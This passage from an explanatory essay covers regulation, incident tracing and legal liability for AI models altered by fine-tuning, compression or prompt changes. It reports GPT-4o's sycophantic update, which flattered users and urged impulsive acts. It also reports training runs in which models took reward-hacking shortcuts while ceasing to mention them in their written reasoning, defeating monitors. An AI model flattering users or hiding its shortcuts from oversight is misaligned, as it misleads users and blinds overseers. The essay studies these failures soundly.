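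| Supplemental type certificate (US aviation) | The company that designed the modification | It must show that the change and everything it affects are safe |
| Predetermined change control plan (US medical devices) | The device's manufacturer | Changes within the approved plan need no new application |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving car to have an authorised self-driving entity. This may be the carmaker, the software developer or another company, but it must have the money and competence for the job. It is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally, including after software updates. The regulator can fine it or withdraw the authorisation, and the Act makes it a criminal offence to give false safety information or withhold it. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

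This arrangement removes most arguments about who was in charge, because nobody can lawfully put a self-driving car on the road until some company accepts the role. Chatbots have no such requirement, and a developer that gives its weights away is unlikely to volunteer to take responsibility for every copy. The arrangement is better suited to a single product, where the application builder could accept the role and then demand test results from its suppliers.

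In the United States, a company needs a supplemental type certificate from the FAA to make a major change to an aircraft somebody else designed. It must show that the modified parts, and the parts they affect, meet the safety requirements, and report later failures. The original manufacturer remains responsible for the original design. A change is major if it could appreciably affect things like weight, strength or reliability, even if it takes little work. Cutting a small hole in a pressurised cabin for an antenna can need far more scrutiny than refitting all the seats.

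The certificates also require whoever installs a modification to determine whether it is compatible with earlier ones. Nobody had this job in the medical case. The aviation system isn't foolproof, since the FAA also certified the 737 MAX.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a faster procedure for changing medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For a language model, the plan might permit rounding the weights to 4 bits as long as the number of requests that the original refuses but the copy answers stays within written limits.

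The EU's exception for "foreseen or planned" changes works much the same way. But such a plan only helps a company that controls the changes, and a host unconnected to that company has no approved plan to follow.

The aviation rule would do the most to close the gap between companies, because it makes whoever changes something responsible for that change. Software would need a much lighter version. A hobbyist who uploads a 4-bit copy of a model for free cannot prepare an aircraft-style application but could at least publish the refusal rate before and after compression, and a commercial host should do more.

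### Should the law name developers or deployers?

In 2024, the dispute over whom to regulate centered on California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. They would also have remained responsible for copies that others fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the bill's main threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

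The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known argument for regulating how models are used. An electric motor can drive a blender, an electric car or a guided bomb, and it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. The maker cannot know every use, and a motor made too weak for a bomb would no longer work in a blender. A model is similar in many ways. An answer about drug doses may be useful to a pharmacist and dangerous to a frightened teenager, and only the company that runs the product knows which of them it serves. A developer that has published its model's weights can't monitor their use.

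The best argument for holding developers accountable is that only they can repair the model for everyone. A developer knows how it trained the model to refuse and has the requests used to test those refusals. If it finds a weakness that appears when the model is compressed to 4 bits, one correction can protect every product built on later versions. Otherwise, a thousand deployers would each have to discover the weakness, and many are small firms that could not afford to. There are also few frontier developers, so a regulator can monitor them all. And unlike a motor, a model is designed to refuse some uses, so a failure to refuse is partly a fault in the product.

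The case for holding developers responsible is stronger for dangers that hardly depend on the setting, such as help with biological weapons. Ng's argument is more convincing for ordinary products, where what counts as harm depends mostly on the setting. The EU's division of duties between model providers and system providers roughly matches this distinction, and seems sensible to that extent.

Both sides tend to consider only the developer and the application builder. The hosting firm that compresses the model is usually a third party. It knows less about the model's refusals than the developer and less about users than the application builder, but it is the only party certain to know that the weights have changed. It should have to test the changed model and tell its customers the results. The developer would need to supply the tests, and the application builder would need to reject any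 copy that came without results.

### What a designation leaves undecided inside the company

If one company trains, compresses and sells the model, it is the provider of both the model and the system, so a regulator knows which company to hold accountable. But all three teams belong to that provider, so its legal status doesn't make any particular team responsible for repeating the refusal test. This gap is harder to notice because the Commission interprets "model" broadly. The compression team's 4-bit copy doesn't count as a new model or create a new provider, so the company's lawyers may have no reason to ask about it.

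The law places some requirements on how companies assign responsibility internally. Providers of high-risk systems will need procedures for managing modifications and a written account of the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Deployers of these systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU's Code of Practice adds roles for systemic risk. None of these rules specifies whether the training lead or the compression lead should test a rounded copy of the model, or who may refuse to accept it.

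There is good reason to let each company decide how to divide safety work among its teams. A start-up with six engineers cannot divide it the way a firm with six thousand does, and a rule that named job titles would soon be out of date. The danger is that a company treats its legal role as settling who is responsible for safety internally. Its compliance officer can correctly record that the company is the provider, the documentation is current and no outside firm has modified the model, even though nobody has checked whether this week's copy still refuses harmful requests.

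The company that regulation holds accountable may not employ the people who change the model. OpenAI names its Irish company as the provider in the EU, but engineers elsewhere in the group may well be the ones who compress a model. The Irish board can only answer for that change if somebody tells it, so the group needs an internal rule about which changes to report and who reports them. The version label can trigger both the refusal test and this report. The compression lead would send the label and the test results to the person who keeps the provider's documentation, and the group would not deploy the new copy until that person confirmed receiving them.

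## Tracing a failure and dividing responsibility for it

A company can assign every duty clearly and still release a bad version of a model. Someone then has to find out which change caused the harm, or the company may fix the wrong thing and question the wrong people. Four AI companies have publicly explained failures in their training, serving or system prompts. Each was describing its own work, so the explanations are probably more reliable about what broke than about who was to blame.

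### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version got through review.

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. This time the changes concerned user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good in its own test, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

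Before launch, the combined model generally scored well on fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

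The user trial was a poor check on this fault because people tend to like answers that agree with them. The new reward signal had the same weakness, so the trial was likely to favour the behaviour the signal had distorted. The testers came closest to an independent check, but their doubts weren't treated as grounds to stop a launch. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

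By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It rewrote the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy also changed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) gives the company's first account, from 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI described the combined effect of several changes, but it wrote only that each "may have played a part" and gave no results for the changes tested in pairs. The combination is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it is the right one.

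### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the company's serving systems.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long inputs | 4 September |
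| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Token selection | 26 August | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 to 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so a few users had far more of their requests misrouted than the average suggests. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message.

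A repair exposed the token fault. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones. Engineers added a workaround. In August they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, much as the hardware locks on the Therac-20 had hidden a software error. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and settings. Even switching on debugging tools could change the symptoms.

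Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. None of this revealed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

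The privacy rules are worth keeping, and they make users' voluntary reports more valuable. Anthropic now plans to test its live systems continuously, with tests that better distinguish a working setup from a broken one. Engineers could not reproduce the token fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there anyway. That was sensible, because going back to an older version requires much less proof than blaming a colleague.

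### A changed system prompt at xAI

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised and required Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. In the statement, xAI gave the time of the change but did not identify who made it.

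xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its code review, according to IT-Online. It promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts so that anyone could inspect them.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that three months earlier, in February, Grok had briefly censored sources that described Musk and Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee who had changed the prompt without approval. The employee behind each incident may deserve blame. But after February, xAI's managers knew that one person could change what Grok told the public, so whoever could have prevented another unapproved change bears some responsibility for the second incident.

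Stricter review of prompts also did not cover every way Grok could change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced Grok's antisemitic answers in July 2025 to an update in the code that feeds the bot. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line from the prompt that xAI blamed for the episode was missing from its published prompts. xAI had been copying prompts to the public page by hand. Willison suggested updating the page automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, which is also good advice for a company's internal records.

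### Training on written reasoning at Google

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. But if training also shapes this reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts. To estimate this effect, Google examined an existing small training run that it had not used for any public model.

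According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer over the course of training, while solutions that looked like reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the shortcuts themselves grew by the same 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. The rest would have fallen from 89 to about 80, so anyone who monitored only the model's words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

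Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the silence, though the two runs may also differ in other ways.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reward calculation accidentally had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected two earlier models. The post speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that it was nobody's job to check them all. If so, this was a problem of many hands within a single stage, training.

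Checking would have taken little effort. Inspecting 100 random episodes would have given a chance of 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent, of finding at least one bad one. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding it. For such rare cases, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that alters only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes.

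### Records that make tracing possible

| Incident | Where the fault lay | Records that helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reward signals in training | A previous version to restore, a list of the combined changes, the testers' comments |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Routing, server settings, token selection | Dated deployments, users' reports, a short program that reproduced the token fault |
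| xAI, May 2025 | System prompt | The exact time of the change |
| Google, October 2026 | Training that acted on the written reasoning | Measurements from the start and end of the run, a comparable run with the reasoning hidden |

A dated log also helps in judging people, because blame depends on what they knew at the time. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records at 18:30 UTC on 12 September that a fault already identified in other models also affected Opus 3. It would be unfair to blame the investigators for not acting on that finding a week earlier without evidence that they had another reason to suspect it.

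Products that use tools also need to log which components handled each request, and in what order. Neumann and Singh point out that an AI agent may choose its tools while it is working, so two requests to the same product can pass through different components.

### How to trace a failure to a stage

Suppose a product starts giving dangerous medical answers after three changes: new safety training, compression to 4 bits and a new filter. The investigators can proceed as follows.

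1. **Save the failing version.** They keep its full version label, the request and the log before anyone repairs it. Protecting users comes first, but an emergency change to the prompt, like the one OpenAI made on the Sunday night, also changes what there is to investigate.
2. **Reproduce the failure.** If a dangerous answer appears 5 per cent of the time, 20 attempts have only a 64 per cent chance of producing one. Sixty attempts raise the chance to 95 per cent.
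3. **Restore the earlier version and repeat the same requests.** If it fails just as often, the fault is older than the three changes, and perhaps users have only now begun to ask such questions.
4. **Add one change at a time to the earlier version.** This shows which changes are enough to cause the failure without the others.
5. **Undo one change at a time in the failing version.** This shows which changes the failure depends on.
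6. **Test the changes in combination.** Three changes give eight possible versions, including the original.
7. **Repair the fault and rerun all the tests.** Anthropic's August repair shows why, since removing the old workaround exposed a new fault.

Steps 4 and 5 can give opposite results. If the failure needs both compression and the new filter, adding either one to the old version doesn't cause the failure, so an investigator who stopped at step 4 would clear them both. Relying on step 5 alone would lead to the same mistake when either change is enough to cause the failure, because undoing just one leaves the failure in place.

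The number of combinations doubles with every change, so ten changes give 1,024. If the changes went live one after another, the investigators can test the version halfway through the list, then halfway through the remaining part, and so on. This finds one harmful change among 64 in six tests, but only if a single change made the product bad and later ones didn't hide the damage. OpenAI combined its changes in a single update and suspected several of them, so its investigators would have done better to test pairs, since a set of ten changes has only 45.

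Some stages are much easier to undo than others. Restoring an old prompt takes minutes, but a team can't remove one reward signal from a trained model. To learn what the signal did, the team has to retrain without it or compare checkpoints from before and after that stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared checkpoints this way and found that most of the safety behaviour it examined in Gemini came from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The sycophancy in OpenAI's model apparently came from reinforcement learning, so investigators should test each stage instead of assuming that a new failure has the same source as the last one.

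### How close each team came to deciding the outcome

Once the tests have shown what each change did, the company may want to express each team's part as a number. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure called the degree of responsibility. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. If no such set of changes exists, the party was not a cause and its degree is 0.

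For example, if a motion passes by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have defeated it by voting the other way, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If it passes by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so *k* is 5 and each scores 1/6.

Now suppose that the training, compression and deployment teams have all failed at their jobs, and a user has come to harm.

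| Failures needed for the harm | Other teams to put right first (*k*) | Score for each team | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 | 1½ |
| Any one | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the harm required all three teams to fail, any one team could have prevented it by doing its job. If any two failures were enough, a team could have prevented it only if one of the other teams had also done its job. If a single failure was enough, all three teams would have had to do their jobs.

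The measure improves on the ordinary test for causes, which clears all three teams in the last two rows.

The scores measure how close each team was to being decisive, not its share of the responsibility. Several teams can be fully decisive at once, so treating the first row's scores as shares would assign 300 per cent of the responsibility. The scores in the last row add up to 1 only by coincidence, because there are three of them and each is 1/3.

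The scores also depend on how the investigator divides the company into teams. Suppose any one team's mistake is enough to cause the failure, and the compression work had been split between two teams that each made such a mistake. Every team's score would drop to 1/4, including the training team's, even though its work hadn't changed. A company with many careless teams could therefore report a very low score for each.

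### Adding what each team believed

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what a party believed before it acted. It is the party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

Say the harm needs two failures. At the handover, the compression team thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that both other teams have done their jobs, a 15 per cent chance that exactly one has failed and a 5 per cent chance that both have. Its own failure would score 0, 1 and 1/2 in those situations, so its blame is

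(0.80 × 0) + (0.15 × 1) + (0.05 × ½) = 0.175.

The deployment team has heard that the safety training was thin, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the compression is bad. If it neglects the filter anyway, its blame is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × ½) = 0.75. All three teams actually failed, so these two teams each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the deployment team gets more than four times as much blame because it knew more about the danger.

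This seems fairer, but it rewards wishful thinking, because a compression team that felt certain its colleagues had done everything right would have zero blame. Chockler and Halpern therefore allowed for using the beliefs that a party ought to have had. That is the right correction, but the formula can't supply those beliefs. Somebody still has to judge what a competent team would have asked, which amounts to applying the knowledge condition for blame.

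### Dividing a measured increase

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a different method, which divides what a group achieves together into shares for its members that add up to the total. It works equally well for dividing damage the group causes.

Take an invented product and send it harmful requests under four conditions:

| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% harmful answers | 4% |
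| Compressed model | 10% | 30% |

The two changes together raise the rate by 28 percentage points, from 2% to 30%. Separately, they raise it by only 8 and 2 points. Shapley's method divides the 28 points by averaging what each change adds across every possible order of introducing them.

| Order | Added by compression | Added by switching off the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Compression first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
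| Filter off first | 30 − 4 = 26 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 17 | 11 |

Compression therefore receives 17 points and the missing filter 11. Compression alone accounts for 8 points and the missing filter alone for 2. The other 18 appear only when both changes are present, and the method assigns 9 of them to each. Treating the two changes alike is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that each is responsible for half of the 18 points.

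The tracing procedure already produces the four rates, so dividing responsibility requires no further measurements. However, any uncertainty in the rates carries over to the division. With a separate random sample of 1,000 requests for each condition, the 17 and the 11 could each be wrong by about 2 points.

Applying the degree of responsibility to the same product requires a yes-or-no outcome, such as a breach of the company's limit on harmful answers. The scores then change with the limit:

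| Limit on harmful answers | Compression | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of 5 per cent, the missing filter scores zero, because compression breaks the limit with or without the filter, and switching off the filter alone never breaks it. Yet the filter would have stopped two-thirds of the harmful answers that reached users. Shapley's method is better for measured damage like this, while the degree of responsibility suits a single event, such as one user's injury.

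### What the numbers leave out

Neither method takes account of duty, foresight or authority. Suppose the deployment team switched off the filter to make the product faster and told nobody, or a manager ordered the team to switch it off despite its written objection. The missing filter accounts for 11 points either way, but the deployment team should answer for them in the first case and the manager in the second. Degrees of blame can reflect part of what each team foresaw, but not whether it had a duty or a choice.

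Similarly, the compression team may have handed over its copy with a clear warning that nobody had tested the refusals. Most of the blame then falls on whoever read the warning and went ahead, even though the 17 points stay the same.

The calculation can also leave out the most important person. Whoever decided to launch GPT-4o despite the testers' doubts may not have changed the model, so a comparison of model versions would assign that person no share. An investigator could add the launch decision to the invented product as a third contributor. Without a launch, users receive no harmful answers, so the total to divide becomes 30 points. Averaged over all six orders, the launch receives 13 points, compression 10 and the missing filter 7. Compression's share was previously 17 and the missing filter's was 11, so both fell although neither team did anything differently.

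Even the choice of starting point depends on a judgement about what each team was supposed to do. The example treats "filter on" as normal. If the company had always sold the product without a filter, the comparison would start at 4 per cent, and compression would account for the entire 26-point increase. The company has to make this judgement before calculating anything, and the best evidence for it is the duties written down before the failure.

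The four original rates are more useful for planning repairs than any division of them. Restoring the uncompressed model would cut harmful answers from 30 to 4 per cent, while switching the filter back on would cut them to 10 per cent. The filter is probably quicker to restore, so the company might switch it on within the hour and replace the model the next day.

To assign blame, the investigator can find the people who made, approved or could have stopped each change that mattered, and ask whether they had a duty to check it, could have known what would follow, and had the authority to act. A large Shapley value is a good reason to examine a change first, but the investigator can't use it to answer these questions.

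### Procedures that leave nobody responsible

A company can also check its decision procedures for problems before anything goes wrong. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if they had an action that would have prevented it whatever everybody else did. A procedure has a responsibility gap if it allows a bad outcome for which nobody is responsible in this strict sense, and it has diffusion of responsibility if two or more people can be responsible at once.

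Their example of diffusion is a river whose fish die only if two factories both pollute it. Each factory could have saved the fish alone, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other. Their example of a gap is a prisoner on death row who escapes execution only if the clemency board and the state governor both support clemency. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

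Companies that release models can have both problems. If users are harmed only when compression and the filter both fail, either team could have prevented the harm, as with the factories. But if the company repairs a fault only when the compression lead reports it and the product owner agrees to pay, and neither would have done so, each can correctly say that acting differently would have changed nothing.

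Having people decide in turn, with full knowledge of earlier decisions, sometimes prevents a gap in which no one is responsible. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that must send a man and a woman in matching colours. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes separately and turn up in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none is responsible. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

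Order does not help the prisoner, though, because the governor can't overrule the board once it has refused. Order can't remove diffusion either, because anyone who could prevent the outcome without knowing the others' choices can still prevent it when they know more.

When all three teams fail, who is responsible under the definition depends on how many failures it takes to cause the harm. If it takes all three, each team could have prevented the harm, and responsibility is diffuse. If one or two are enough, no team could have prevented it alone, so there is a responsibility gap, even if each team knows what the earlier ones did. A final approver who sees the test results and can refuse the release would close that gap, since refusing always prevents the harm. Other people may still share the responsibility, because adding an approver does not remove a team's ability to prevent the failure.

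Finding such problems by hand is practical only for small procedures. Three yes-or-no decisions give 8 combinations, while 30 give more than a billion. Jiang and Naumov prove that no shortcut is likely to work in general. Showing that a procedure has no gaps means showing that for every bad outcome, some person has an action that succeeds against every later choice by the others. This alternation of "every", "some" and "every" makes the problem Π₃-complete, well beyond what computer scientists expect any efficient program to solve. Ruling out diffusion is one level easier (Π₂-complete), and so, to the researchers' surprise, is ruling out gaps and diffusion together. A company can still check its release procedure if it limits the check to the few people who can stop a release.

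Few companies should want a single person to decide everything, although Jiang and Naumov note that this would avoid both problems. Two people who can each stop a dangerous release are usually safer than one. Jiang and Naumov treat diffusion of responsibility as a defect because people may leave the work to one another, but a company can keep both people if each has a different test to run.

The definition also shares the weakness of the numerical measures. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind, too heavy to stop in time, hit his car and broke his neck. Under the definition, the uncle was responsible because he could have prevented the collision by driving on, while the lorry driver was not because by then he could no longer prevent it. The result might change if the analysis began a minute earlier, when the driver could perhaps have kept a greater distance. Similarly,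 an investigator who starts with the launch meeting may excuse the manager who, months before, set a date that left no time for testing.

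## Who pays when an altered model causes harm

An injured user needs money for treatment and lost earnings, whichever company the regulator names as provider. When several companies contributed to the accident, courts have to decide how much each one owes. The amount each company ends up paying can depend as much on which of them are still able to pay as on which made the worst mistake.

### Dividing a loss of one million euros

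Suppose the user in the invented medical case loses €1 million and three companies contributed to the loss. A developer trained the model, a host rounded its weights to 4 bits without testing its refusals, and an application builder sold the chatbot with a badly tuned filter. A court assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the developer, 50 per cent to the host and 30 per cent to the builder. Judges and juries base such percentages on how badly each party behaved and how much it contributed to the harm. Numerical measures of responsibility could inform that judgement, but no court has to follow them.

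If all three companies can pay, each pays its share. Suppose the host is insolvent and has nothing left. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the user never receives the host's €500,000. Under joint and several liability, each company owes the user the whole sum, so the user can collect it from whichever company has money. A company that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution or recourse.

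If the builder pays the full €1 million, it can recover €200,000 from the developer but nothing from the host. Some legal systems leave the builder with the host's share, while others divide it among the remaining companies in proportion to their fault, here 2 to 3.

Contracts can shift the loss again through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone else's loss. If the builder agreed to indemnify the developer, the builder bears the whole loss. If the host had indemnified the builder, that promise would now be worthless unless the host also had insurance, so a builder should ask its host for proof of both the indemnity and the insurance.

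| Situation | Developer pays (€) | Host pays (€) | Builder pays (€) | User receives (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | 200,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Host insolvent, several liability | 200,000 | 0 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Host insolvent, joint liability, builder bears the host's share | 200,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Host insolvent, joint liability, the others split the host's share | 400,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
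| Host insolvent, joint liability, builder indemnified the developer | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Some places mix the rules. In most injury cases, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If the €1 million consisted of €600,000 in economic losses and €400,000 for suffering, the user would receive €600,000 plus half of €400,000, or €800,000. But California's courts hold companies in the supply chain of a single defective product jointly liable for both kinds of loss.

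Joint liability can be hard on a company with a small share of the fault. If the builder also became insolvent, the developer would pay €1 million despite having only 20 per cent of the fault. But somebody has to bear an insolvent company's share, and the user had no say in which host the builder chose. The companies could at least have checked each other's finances.

In practice, bargaining power decides the terms of many contracts. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh find that large providers offer most customers non-negotiable standard terms and disclaim liability for what happens when people use their services, according to a summary of their article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The firm replies that critics may underestimate how hard it would be to negotiate a separate contract with every customer.

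### Fault shares in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A crash in Florida shows how several liability works in practice. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million was about $43 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and they could not collect the other $86 million from Tesla.

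The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla, with a third of the fault, therefore owes $243 million in total. It argued that McGee deserved sole blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Insurance Journal, 2026), but the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

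The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which three states ask the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla at all when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a party can behave very badly and still cause only a third of the harm, which weakens the objection. Whether Tesla behaved that badly is for the appeal court to decide.

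### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) imposes joint liability for defective products. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The compression team's best defence, that it met its acceptance rule, would therefore not protect a company from such a claim.

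The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability on their own, so an applicant whom a compressed hiring model unfairly rejected would have to claim under another law.

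Chatbots are a hard case because the directive does not count information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a dangerous answer about medicines is also only information. The user could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. Courts have not yet decided the question, but the user's argument is stronger because the new directive explicitly covers AI systems.

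If the user wins that argument, all three companies in the example could owe the full €1 million. The builder is the manufacturer of the chatbot and is also liable for defective components that it chose to integrate. The developer and the host may each have supplied such a component, since the definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A company that pays can claim from the others under national law. None of them can use a contract to limit what it owes the user. The user's own carelessness can reduce the sum, but an outsider's does not.

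The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. A company that never ran a refusal test has no result to disclose. But if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that one is likely, and the court then presumes the defect unless the company rebuts it. A company with a good refusal test on the exact version it sold would find that much easier.

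### Is quantization a substantial modification?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes liable as a manufacturer. A court first checks whether product safety rules define a substantial modification for that kind of product. If they set no threshold, the directive requires two things:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
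- It also changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

The number of bits is not enough to answer either question, since some of Kadadekar's 4-bit copies lost most of their refusals and others hardly changed. A large loss surely increases the risk, but a court could reasonably treat a loss of a point or two as no real increase.

The foresight requirement is harder to apply. A developer might write in its risk assessment that users will probably round the weights to 4 bits. If that is enough to make the change "foreseen", the host is not liable by this route, even if its copy no longer refuses most of the requests that the original refused. A more sensible test would be whether the developer foresaw the change in performance, because a developer can expect 4-bit copies in general without knowing that a particular method removes refusals. On that reading, a copy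 would be a substantial modification if it unexpectedly stopped refusing, but not if it stayed within limits the developer had tested.

The threshold for liability as a manufacturer is much lower than the AI Act's threshold of one-third of the original computing power. A host can therefore be liable as a manufacturer even if it has almost no duties as a model provider.

The question may matter less to a host that runs the model inside someone else's chatbot, because the host could be liable for a defective component anyway. It matters more to a company that sells or distributes altered weights. That company can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product it did not change, which is difficult after rounding because rounding affects nearly all the weights. The most useful evidence would be a test showing that the original 16-bit model gives the same dangerous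 answer.

The developer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the weights. The user could answer that rounding is routine, and that a model which stops refusing harmful requests after routine treatment was unsafe from the start. The defence also fails if the modification was within the developer's control, which includes authorising someone else to make it. A licence that lets everyone alter the weights might count as authorisation, so developers of open-weight models have good reason to want an early ruling. For added components, however, the directive's introduction does not treat merely making a connection possible, or failing to forbid it, as consent.

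A company that both trains and compresses the model cannot use these arguments. It controls the modification, so it cannot defend itself by saying that the defect appeared after the first release.

### What national law still decides

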